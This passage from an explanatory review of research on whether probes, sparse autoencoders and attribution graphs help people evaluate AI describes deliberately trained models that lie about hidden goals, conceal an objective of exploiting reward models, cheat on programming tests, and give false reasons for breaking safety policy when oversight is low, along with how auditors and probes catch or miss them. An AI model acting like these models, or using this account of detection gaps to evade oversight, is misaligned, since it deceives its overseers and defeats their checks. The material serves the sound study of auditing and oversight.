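They also trusted their chatbots more (5.60 versus 5.13 on a seven-point scale). This was the only significant difference among ten comparisons of the two groups' questionnaire answers, and only barely so (*p* = 0.042). The group with the chart had also started out slightly more trusting, and the rise in trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. If the chart did raise trust, that isn't reassuring, because the two groups' chatbots were no different.

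One participant's comment is more encouraging, though it is only one anecdote. This person had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritising them, and then received false information from it, so the chart worked as an early warning should.

### A larger trial with a moving display

The same team then ran a trial with 246 people that did measure judgments. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six traits. They took the activation at the end of the user's latest message, just before the chatbot replied, and divided by the squared length of the trait direction *v*:

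$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

With the same invented numbers, the score is now 7 divided by 5, or 1.4. Dividing by the square expresses the score as a multiple of the trait direction, which makes traits easier to compare. The researchers again rescaled the results for the chart.

Everyone took part in two sessions. In each, they read a chatbot's instructions, predicted its six traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and then rated the traits. One chatbot was a helpful assistant and the other a bold character willing to role-play. Nobody had a display in the first session. In the second, 81 people again had none, 85 saw a static chart based only on the instructions, and 80 saw a dynamic chart that changed after every message. The dynamic version also showed each trait's history in a panel and marked the biggest change.

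The researchers measured each person's *calibration error*, which is the typical distance between the person's ratings and the model's scores over the six traits:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(\text{rating}_t - \text{score}_t)^2}$$

The main analysis compared people's ratings after the chat with the average scores over the conversation. People with either display made smaller errors than people with none (*d* = −0.36, about a third of a standard deviation). Errors were also smaller with the dynamic display than with the static one (*d* = −0.32). The benefits were concentrated among people who talked to the role-playing character, whose traits were harder to predict. Only people who never had a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot.

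People's ratings were checked against the same scores that the display showed, rather than an independent measure of how the chatbot behaved. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from reading the display rather than from understanding the chatbot, which makes the result weaker evidence for showing people internal readings. Suppose a chatbot comforts a user while its empathy score is −0.4. Someone who copies the chart has no error, and someone who reads the replies and rates the chatbot at 0.8 is off by 1.2, even if the score is wrong. Other tests of internal evidence can have the same problem.

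Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so they couldn't just read off one number. This is partly convincing, because the static chart contained no information about later turns and people with the dynamic one had to combine many readings. But people who combine readings are still relying on the display. One of the most accurate participants described comparing the percentages throughout the conversation and noting which questions changed them. The effect was also largest (*d* = −0.49) for the predictions people made before chatting, when the scores they had to match were on the screen beside the rating form.

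Another participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends, looked at the dynamic display and decided to ignore it, saying "I can read how the AI responded". The replies seemed supportive, and the participant gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the researchers counted the participant's rating as a large error. The participant may have missed something, or the score may have measured empathy poorly in that conversation.

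There is some reason to trust the scores. They closely matched the level of each trait set in the test instructions, and simulated messages meant to bring out a trait moved them in the right direction. However, messages meant to provoke sycophancy raised the assistant's sycophancy score by only 0.06, compared with a 0.66 increase for empathy. Asking other people to rate the same conversations would provide an outside check, but only on what is visible in the text. If the display is meant to reveal what readers can't see, their disagreement with it doesn't prove it wrong. To settle whether the scores are accurate, researchers need cases where they know the truth about the model from another source.

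### Lies that look the same on the page

One such source is the model's training. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a model that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was honest. With the models' private reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a reader would have had no way to tell them apart. A probe on the activations scored the lie higher than the honest denial 99.5 per cent of the time. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials.

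The researchers drew the probe's training examples from a collection of 163,016 transcripts, labelled for whether the assistant had said something it had reason to treat as false. In nearly all of them, the evidence was in the text, for example when an assistant misreported the output of a tool. The probe still worked on falsehoods that left no trace in the text. It also did well on Chinese models' false answers to politically sensitive questions, and on test questions where a hint had led a model to change the answer it reliably gave without one.

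An evaluator may not need a probe to get this information. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, this comparison separated lies from honest denials about as well as the same type of probe did, with median scores of 91.3 per cent for the comparison and 90.8 per cent for the probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model answers "yes" whenever someone asks if a conclusion follows logically. Half of the conclusions don't follow, and the model's answers don't show which ones do. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 per cent of the time, while small differences in how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" did so 88.7 per cent of the time. These probabilities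 don't appear in the transcript either, but they are much easier to obtain than a trained probe. That makes them the natural baseline for internal evidence, as confidence scores were in the studies of decision support.

The probes could also mislead an evaluator. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials to these customers. When the system prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the model gave the same denial, but the probe caught it only 2 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona, which they had trained to behave like the original model, may not represent itself as having the goal. An evaluator who asked as a free user would get a reassuring reading about a model that was misleading business customers.

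Earlier probes have a weaker record. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on new types of lies, particularly those a reader couldn't infer from the transcript. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points to the training data, where lying can be mixed up with other concepts that a probe then learns instead. The newer results suggest that more varied training data can prevent some of these failures. These tests show that activations can contain information missing from a transcript, but they included no human evaluators, so they don't show that people can use it.

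### How often an alarm is right

A person who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the answer is wrong. The probe's hit rate doesn't settle that, because the likelihood also depends on how common wrong answers are. If a fraction *p* of answers are wrong, and the probe flags a fraction *t* of the wrong ones and *f* of the right ones, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

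Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a probe flags 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones. It flags 80 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so 47 per cent of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same probe would flag 8 wrong answers and 99 right ones, so about 7 per cent of the flagged answers would be wrong.

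Rejecting every flagged answer would be a mistake in both cases. With 10 per cent of answers wrong, an evaluator who accepted everything would give 900 correct verdicts out of 1,000, while one who rejected the flagged answers would give 890. With 1 per cent wrong, the figures are 990 and 899. Rejecting answers on the alarm alone improves accuracy only if more than half of the flagged answers are wrong. The alarm is still useful for deciding which answers to check. In the first case, a flagged answer has a 47 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 10 per cent for all answers and 2.4 per cent for unflagged ones.

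*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports F1 scores for a probe that detects made-up content. F1 is high only if the probe catches most of the errors and most of its alarms are correct. The probe scored 0.763 overall but about 0.40 on two models that made things up in only about 10 per cent of their responses.

Raising a probe's threshold reduces false alarms, but the probe then misses more real cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents scored a falsified case higher than an honest one 97.9 per cent of the time. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2 per cent of ordinary turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the falsified cases. When the threshold allowed only 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. Someone who saw only the 97.9 per cent figure would probably trust the probe too much when it raised no alarm.

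### When a machine says someone is lying

Nobody seems to have tested how evaluators respond when a probe flags a chatbot's statement as a lie. The nearest evidence concerns lies told by people. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 participants written accounts of events such as car accidents and missed deadlines. Half the accounts were lies. Each account came with an AI lie detector's verdict on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The detector was fictitious, and the researchers set its accuracy at 89 per cent for some participants and 54 per cent for others.

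Participants resisted the detector when it labeled an account a lie. Their verdicts on those accounts were on average 19.4 points closer to the truthful end of the 100-point scale. When it labeled an account true, their verdicts moved only 5.25 points toward the other end. The higher the detector's confidence in a lie label, the further participants moved from that label.

The growing gap between people's answers and the detector's doesn't show that confidence itself puts people off, because the gap would also grow if people ignored the detector. Someone who always answered 60 would be 15 points away from a low-confidence accusation at 45 and 55 points away from a high-confidence one at 5. Loconte and colleagues also point to a general tendency to assume that others are honest, and to the social consequences of calling someone a liar.

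Whatever its cause, the resistance made people less accurate. On a measure of how well verdicts separated true accounts from lies, where guessing scores 0.5, the accurate detector alone scored 0.90, but the people it advised scored 0.76. With the poor detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector 0.54, which was not a significant difference. There was no group without a detector, but people generally do little better than chance at this task, so participants probably did benefit from the accurate detector, even though they relied on it too little.

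In the studies of decision support, people more often had the opposite problem and accepted too much of the AI's advice. The two findings are compatible, since both groups tended to accept what was in front of them, whether an AI's recommendation or a stranger's story. An evaluator reading a fluent answer beside a probe's warning might well side with the answer. But accusing a chatbot of lying has few social consequences, so she might believe the warning more readily than these participants did. How readily she should believe it depends on how common lies are. Half of the accounts in this experiment were false, so doubting an accurate detector led to many mistakes. If only 1 answer in 100 were false, it would be sensible to doubt most alarms.

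People's reactions may also depend on whether they asked for the reading. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which people who chose to see an algorithm's predictions followed its accusations more often than people who saw them automatically. A reading that is always displayed may therefore influence evaluators less than one they request, though people who request a reading may already be more inclined to believe it.

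### Using the probe to choose what people check

A probe can help people even if they don't interpret its readings. It can rank a model's answers from most to least suspicious, and people can check as many as they have time for, starting at the top. They judge each answer against the evidence as they normally would, so a false alarm wastes some of their time but doesn't push them towards a wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues used an AI rater's confidence this way in their trial of fact-checking assistance, and Wang (2026) tried it with probes in *Confidently Wrong*.

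Wang gave three small open models about 6,100 questions on companies' financial filings, such as how much a figure had changed between two years. A probe on each model's activations ranked the answers from most to least suspicious, and Wang calculated how many of the errors would be in the top 20 per cent. Wang compared the probe with methods that use only the model's output probabilities. One method, P(True), involves asking the model whether its own answer is correct and measuring the probability it gives to "true". Another combines P(True) with the probabilities of the words in the answer.

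| How the answers were ranked | Errors caught, Qwen3-8B (%) | Errors caught, Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Errors caught, Gemma-2-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| P(True) | 37 | 36 | 32 |
| Combined output signals | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Probe | 45 | 38 | 44 |

Qwen3-8B got about 301 of every 1,000 answers wrong. Reviewers who checked 200 of those 1,000 answers at random would see about 60 of the errors. They would see 114 if the output signals chose which answers to check, and 135 if the probe did. Most of the improvement over random checking is therefore available without looking inside the model. Using the probe instead of the output signals would show reviewers about 21 more errors per 1,000 answers for Qwen3-8B, and no more for Llama-3.1-8B.

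The probe helped most with mistakes that the model made consistently. Wang had each model answer again eight times and called an answer confident if all eight attempts agreed with it. Between 15 and 23 per cent of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. A reviewer guided by the model's apparent certainty would probably skip these errors. At the same 20 per cent budget, the probe caught 40 per cent of Qwen3-8B's confident errors, while the combined output signals caught 25 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 26 and 11 per cent, even though the probe caught no more errors overall. The probe's advantage was largest when a model read the right numbers but did the wrong calculation, or got the sign wrong.

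Some of the probe's success may come from information that is also in the text. A probe that Wang trained on the activations of a network with random weights still ranked a wrong answer above a right one 62.5 per cent of the time, presumably by using surface features such as wording. The real probe did so 78.6 per cent of the time on Qwen3-8B. Wang didn't compare it with a second model that reads the answer and looks for mistakes, another obvious way to choose what people check.

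No people took part in the experiment either. The calculation assumes that a reviewer recognises every error she is shown. If she recognised only 70 per cent, she would catch about 95 of the 135 errors, and the ranking wouldn't help her recognise the rest. If she knew how the answers had been chosen, she might also become too suspicious and reject some of the 65 correct answers among the 200. The 800 unchecked answers would still contain about 166 errors, so a low place in the ranking would be a poor reason to accept an answer.

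How well a probe ranks answers also depends on whether it suits the task. Wang trained probes on one set of financial questions and tested them on another, which had shorter questions and also drew on company reports. On the second set, the probes ranked answers noticeably worse than before, and usually worse than the output signals they were meant to improve on. To use a probe on a new kind of question, a bank would first have to retrain it on answers its staff had checked.

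## Can investigators find a hidden fault by looking inside a model?

The reviewers in Wang's calculation would know what to look for, because they could compare each answer with a company's filings. An investigator who has to approve or reject a whole model may not know whether it has a fault, or what kind. The model might rely on an irrelevant cue, treat some users differently or pursue a goal that its developers didn't intend. Researchers study this kind of search by planting a fault in a model, then asking people who don't know about it to judge the model or find the fault.

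### Cues that people weren't looking for

Image classifiers often learn shortcuts, such as recognising an animal by its usual background. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately created a shortcut by training a classifier on pictures that always showed birds against the sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier could tell sky from bamboo 97 per cent of the time in pictures with no animals in them. Heatmaps highlighted the background, so they contained the information an investigator would need to find the shortcut.

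The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs alongside each model's predicted breeds and heatmaps. They rated how likely they would be to recommend each model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model was sound, and the others each had one of four faults. The median rating for the model that relied on the background was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heatmap, compared with 3 or 4 for the sound model. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

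Testers rejected the other faulty models more firmly. For example, a model trained on partly mislabelled photographs got a median rating of 1 or 2. But they rejected these models mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could see without a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would judge the same way on a task they knew nothing about.

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, looked at investigators who don't know which cue to suspect. In one test, they trained networks to sort hand X-rays by age group, after adding a hospital tag to every X-ray from children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network *F* relied on the tag *c*, they added it to X-rays that the network had put in other groups. They then counted how often the network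 switched to the tagged group *j*:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(F(x + c) = j \;\big|\; F(x) \neq j\big)$$

If adding the tag moves 90 of 100 X-rays into the tagged group, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue they tested.

When a faulty network analysed a tagged X-ray, the heatmaps highlighted the tag. But an investigator who had only untagged X-rays would get no clear warning. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag for sound networks that ignored it, which could lead someone to reject a good model. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, heatmaps didn't reliably reveal it even to researchers who knew it was there.

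The same study included an experiment in which 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. One of two groups received a warning that the models might rely on irrelevant cues. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw a heatmap, a list of the training images that had most influenced the model, or results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named in advance, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

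| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. The heatmaps may have helped a little, since people who saw them rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one even without a warning. But they still gave the faulty model a 3, the middle of the scale, which wouldn't stop anyone from using it. The medians are also erratic. People who had the warning but saw only predictions rated the faulty model higher than the sound one, which is hard to explain except by chance.

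TCAV's success depended on the warning because the tool can test whether a model relies on stripes only if someone first thinks to check for them.

### Sixty-seven features and a familiar concept

Features can help with this problem because a sparse autoencoder finds them without anyone naming a concept in advance. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used features in SHIFT, the experiment mentioned earlier as a first test of cognition-based oversight. They trained a small classifier to tell professors from nurses based on their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every label right from gender alone.

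They tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that used only gender would be right about profession 50 per cent of the time, and its answers would match gender 100 per cent of the time. The actual classifier had mostly learned gender. It was right about profession 61.9 per cent of the time, and its answers matched gender 87.4 per cent of the time.

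The researchers next looked for the features that influenced the classifier most. For each feature *a*, they estimated how much the classifier's error *m* on a biography *x* would change if they set the feature to zero:

$$\text{effect}(a) = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log P(\text{correct label} \mid x)$$

For example, if removing a feature lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, the error rises from about 0.11 to 0.51, an effect of about 0.4. The researchers kept the 67 features with large enough effects, then read the passages that most activated each one and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies, and set all 55 to zero.

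| Classifier | Right about profession (%) | Answer matches gender (%) | Right in its worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Retraining on the original biased data didn't make the classifier rely on gender again. It was about as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data, though the person choosing the features didn't need that data. Marks and colleagues also used the balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing those gave the same accuracy on profession but only 62.9 per cent in the worst group, so the human judgments were at least as good as a choice made with the right answers available. The method wouldn't have worked on individual neurons, because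 the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

Still, this was an unusually easy judgment. Most people can recognise a feature that responds to "she" and "her", and gender obviously shouldn't decide whether someone is a nurse. The task was narrow enough to leave only 67 features to read. The researchers who judged them had also built the training data, so they knew that gender was the problem. They present SHIFT as a method for removing unwanted cues without knowing in advance what those cues are. The procedure doesn't require that knowledge, but everyone who judged features in the experiment had it. A sparse autoencoder also doesn't capture everything in the activations, so a fault in the part it leaves out would not appear among the features that people read.

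Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, watched five PhD students who study interpretability explore features with less guidance. The students spent 30 minutes with a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Its autoencoder had 6,144 features, too many to read, so the software ranked them. One ranking ordered features by how often the classifier was wrong on the articles that activated them. If a feature was active in 200 articles and the classifier got 60 of them wrong, its error rate would be 30 per cent.

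The students found the rankings helpful, but they had trouble working out what some features meant from the few words the software displayed around each activation. When a feature had a high error rate, they sometimes couldn't tell whether the classifier had misjudged the articles or the dataset had the wrong labels. Some also doubted the quality of the features. Kerrigan and colleagues ran the session to get feedback on their software. They didn't plant a fault or count correct discoveries, so the session can't show whether features help people find real problems.

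### A chatbot that exploits its judges

In an *auditing game*, investigators look for a fault that someone else has deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a game, played by four teams of researchers. The fault involved reward models, which imitate human judgment to score a chatbot's answers during training. The chatbot learns to give answers that score highly, so it can learn to exploit a reward model's systematic mistakes.

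Anthropic invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for dishes like omelettes. The company first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described all 52 mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other 5, though it was not directly trained to. All that the 52 behaviours shared was the claim that reward models score them highly, so Anthropic concluded that the model had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. At first the model readily disclosed this objective, so the company also trained it to keep this secret.

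The four teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. They had different levels of access to the model and to a sample of its training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, Anthropic told each team about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team then had to explain what caused it and list any other bad behaviours with the same cause.

Some of the teams' methods involved inspecting the model's outputs. Investigators chatted with the model, noted its odd habits and asked it to rate its own personality. It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening of a supposedly private note for the model to continue, and it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. Other investigators used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active when the model behaved oddly.

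Three teams gave the correct answer. All three had found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' mistakes. They could then read the full list there or ask the model about the subject. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

This result is easy to overinterpret. If access to the data made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, the chance that it would be the team without access is given by Fisher's exact test:

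$$p = \frac{\binom{3}{3}\binom{1}{0}}{\binom{4}{3}} = \frac{1}{4} = 0.25$$

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, and four teams are too few to reach that, whatever their results. The comparison also concerns access to training data rather than to the model's internals. Because the teams had different access to both, their results can't show how much the internals contributed. Anthropic itself advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

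### Searching features and searching text

The best evidence from the game that internals help investigators comes from the most successful team. A single researcher on that team found the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature was most active on training passages about the reward models' mistakes.

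Anthropic later found the documents equally well by using the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to a query. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so an investigator could have made the connection without looking inside the model, even though the method at first seemed to extract something the model was concealing.

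With a different query, the features revealed something that a text search didn't. Suppose an auditor wants to know why a model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. If she searches using the recipe, she finds other recipes. But when Anthropic looked at the features that were active while the model wrote it, some were about cooking and others were about the reward models' mistakes. By switching the features about mistakes off and on, the researchers confirmed that these had caused the model to add chocolate.

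That is stronger evidence for uplift than the 90-minute success, but it comes from researchers who already knew the answer. An auditor who didn't would have to notice one feature about reward models in a list where the others were about eggs and butter, and realise that it mattered. Anthropic concludes that its work doesn't establish whether interpretability is useful for audits in practice.

The training data also made the problem easier. A real fault may not have a small set of documents that explains it completely, and an outside auditor may not be allowed to see the data.

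### A public version of the same fault

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar model that anyone can audit, using the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. The new model hid its objective better than Anthropic's did. One trick from the original work is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since training a chatbot to keep a secret may not affect what it writes in the user's role. In Anthropic's model, this revealed information about the reward models' mistakes in 1.2 per cent of samples. Describing the assistant in the third person and letting the model finish the sentence did so in 11.4 per cent. In the new model, both rates fell to almost zero after it was trained not to confess.

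Even so, one feature in a sparse autoencoder was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, used unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or told users to vote. These are all among the invented mistakes, and the feature was also active on the documents that had described them. Unlike the autoencoder in Anthropic's game, this one hadn't been trained on those documents, so auditors may be able to use a standard autoencoder without training a new one for every model they suspect.

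Finding such a feature is harder than recognising it afterwards. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mostly to text about chemistry, machine learning and other technical subjects. An auditor who saw the label "technical and scientific content" would have little reason to investigate further. The researchers knew which behaviours to compare it with, and they looked only at the 20 most active features. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run a game with people and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

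### Agents in place of auditors

A person can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards she knows the answer, but an AI agent can start again with no memory of the last attempt. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses agents to compare many tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model praises everything that Anthropic researchers send it but responds normally to other people. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. The 56 models cover every combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them (example conversations or documents describing the behaviour) and two kinds of training meant to discourage confessions.

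The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most tests it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

When the agent could only chat with the audited model, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The most useful tools all relied on inspecting outputs. In these, a second model wrote many varied prompts and showed the agent all the replies. The best one let the audited model continue plain text without the usual chat format, and it raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

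Tools that use the model's internals helped only with some models. The easiest models to audit were those that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these, the agent succeeded 40.2 per cent of the time by chatting alone, and 46.9 per cent of the time on average with the five internal tools. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the internal tools than by chatting alone. One tool, which altered the model's activations to make its answers more honest, was harmful overall, reducing success to 22.3 per cent.

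Even so, internal evidence occasionally gave the agent the clue it needed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users brought up specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had features from a sparse autoencoder, because features about governance and regulation led it to ask the right questions. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with two of the tools for varied prompting, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, much as a natural-language autoencoder does.

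### Good evidence that the investigator can't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether each tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent find the behaviour. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three causes.

In two-thirds of the attempts where the agent had a tool for making the model continue plain text, it never used the tool. In other cases, the tool distracted the agent, because models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

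The third cause, failing to form the right hypothesis, is the most relevant to internal evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving them. The autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model cheated on tests.

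Because of this gap, we can't predict how useful a tool will be to an investigator from its accuracy when tested alone. Such a test measures only whether the evidence contains new information, which is one of the three conditions for uplift. An audit also requires the investigator to work out what to check next.

### When it is enough to ask the model

A tool for inspecting a model's internals can seem useful only because nobody has asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues controlled for this by training 720 small models to follow hidden rules and varying how the models were trained to explain their decisions. One model, for example, decides whether to violate a safety policy based on ten facts about the situation. Its hidden rule might be to violate the policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. A third of the models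 learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false reason based on irrelevant facts, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and sometimes one further piece of information. The agent wrote down the rule it thought the model was following, and another model used that rule to predict the decisions in 90 new cases. The table shows how often these predictions matched the first model's real decisions.

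| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation (%) | Truthful explanations (%) | False explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Best gradient-based scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Attribution-based circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any of the internal tools. When they didn't, the best tool improved predictions by 4 or 5 points. It used gradients to score how much each fact contributed to the decision. Autoencoder features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

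Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. For an investigator who makes the best possible use of everything she has,

$$0 \le A_{\text{with tool}} - A_{\text{without tool}} \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2}}$$

The *A* terms are her accuracy in predicting the model's decision on a new case. *I* is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about that decision to what she could work out from the ten decisions, the model's explanation and the facts of the case. If *I* is zero, the tool can't improve her accuracy. If it is 0.005 nats, her accuracy can rise by at most 5 percentage points. A real investigator may gain less or even lose accuracy, because she doesn't always make the best use of what she sees.

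Investigators could have got part of the 5-point gain without looking inside the model. The researchers wrote a simple program designed for rules that were decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. The program took a majority vote among many trees that fitted the ten decisions. Without access to the model's internals or explanations, it was right 77.1 per cent of the time on models with no training in explanation and 78.5 per cent of the time on models that gave false explanations. The agent with gradient scores was only 2.6 and 0.2 points more accurate. But the program had an advantage because it was built using the form of the hidden rule, which an auditor rarely knows.

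Accuracy on new cases may also understate what the gradient scores revealed, because they were much better at showing which facts mattered than at showing exact thresholds. On models with no training in explanation, they raised the F1 score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent. An evaluator who learned that a model was more willing to break rules when logging was off would have enough reason to reject it, even without knowing whether the risk threshold was 60 or 70.

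### What agents can tell us about people

Some of these results should also apply to people. The limit that Zhong and colleagues prove holds for any investigator, so a reading with no extra information about the model's decisions can't help a person either. In a further analysis of one scenario, scores from the autoencoder features were no better than chance at showing which facts mattered, and a person looking at them would have had the same problem. But the models were small and their rules artificial, so features might be more informative in a larger model with a more natural fault.

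Planted faults may also be unusually easy for people and agents to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model. A fault that arose gradually during ordinary training could be spread across more of the model.

The agents' success rates are a poor guide to how often people would succeed. An agent that ignores a tool in most of its attempts isn't much like the researcher who searched through features for 90 minutes, but it can read thousands of words of output without getting tired. Stronger agents may also make better use of the same tools. Tools seem likely to distract people too, since the apartment study found that people could overlook an obvious problem when shown a model's coefficients. But that study involved a different task, so we can't infer from it which auditing tools would distract people or how badly.

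The auditing games also leave out part of an evaluator's job, which is to approve models without faults. Anthropic's teams knew that their model had a fault, and every model in *AuditBench* has one. The agent could make ten guesses with no penalty for nine wrong ones. An evaluator who has ten suspicions and can't tell which, if any, are real might reject a sound model, or waste so much time on the first few that she approves a faulty one.

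## What can an attribution graph tell someone checking a model's reasoning?

The auditors in the previous section had to find a fault somewhere in a model. Sometimes an evaluator has the narrower job of checking whether a model reached a particular answer through the reasoning it wrote. Attribution graphs suit this job better than most internal evidence because each graph covers one word of output on one prompt.

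### How researchers build a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's method. A language model contains attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers train a substitute for the MLPs, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLPs will output instead of rewriting the activations it receives. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The substitute's prediction for layer ℓ is

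$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here *a* lists how active the features at layer ℓ′ are, and *W* converts those activations into contributions to layer ℓ.

The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. When a substitute completely replaced the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time, on a set of prompts that excluded the most predictable ones.

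The substitute doesn't match the original model closely enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers add corrections for whatever it gets wrong. These corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other position, at the original model's values. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may reach that output in a different way.

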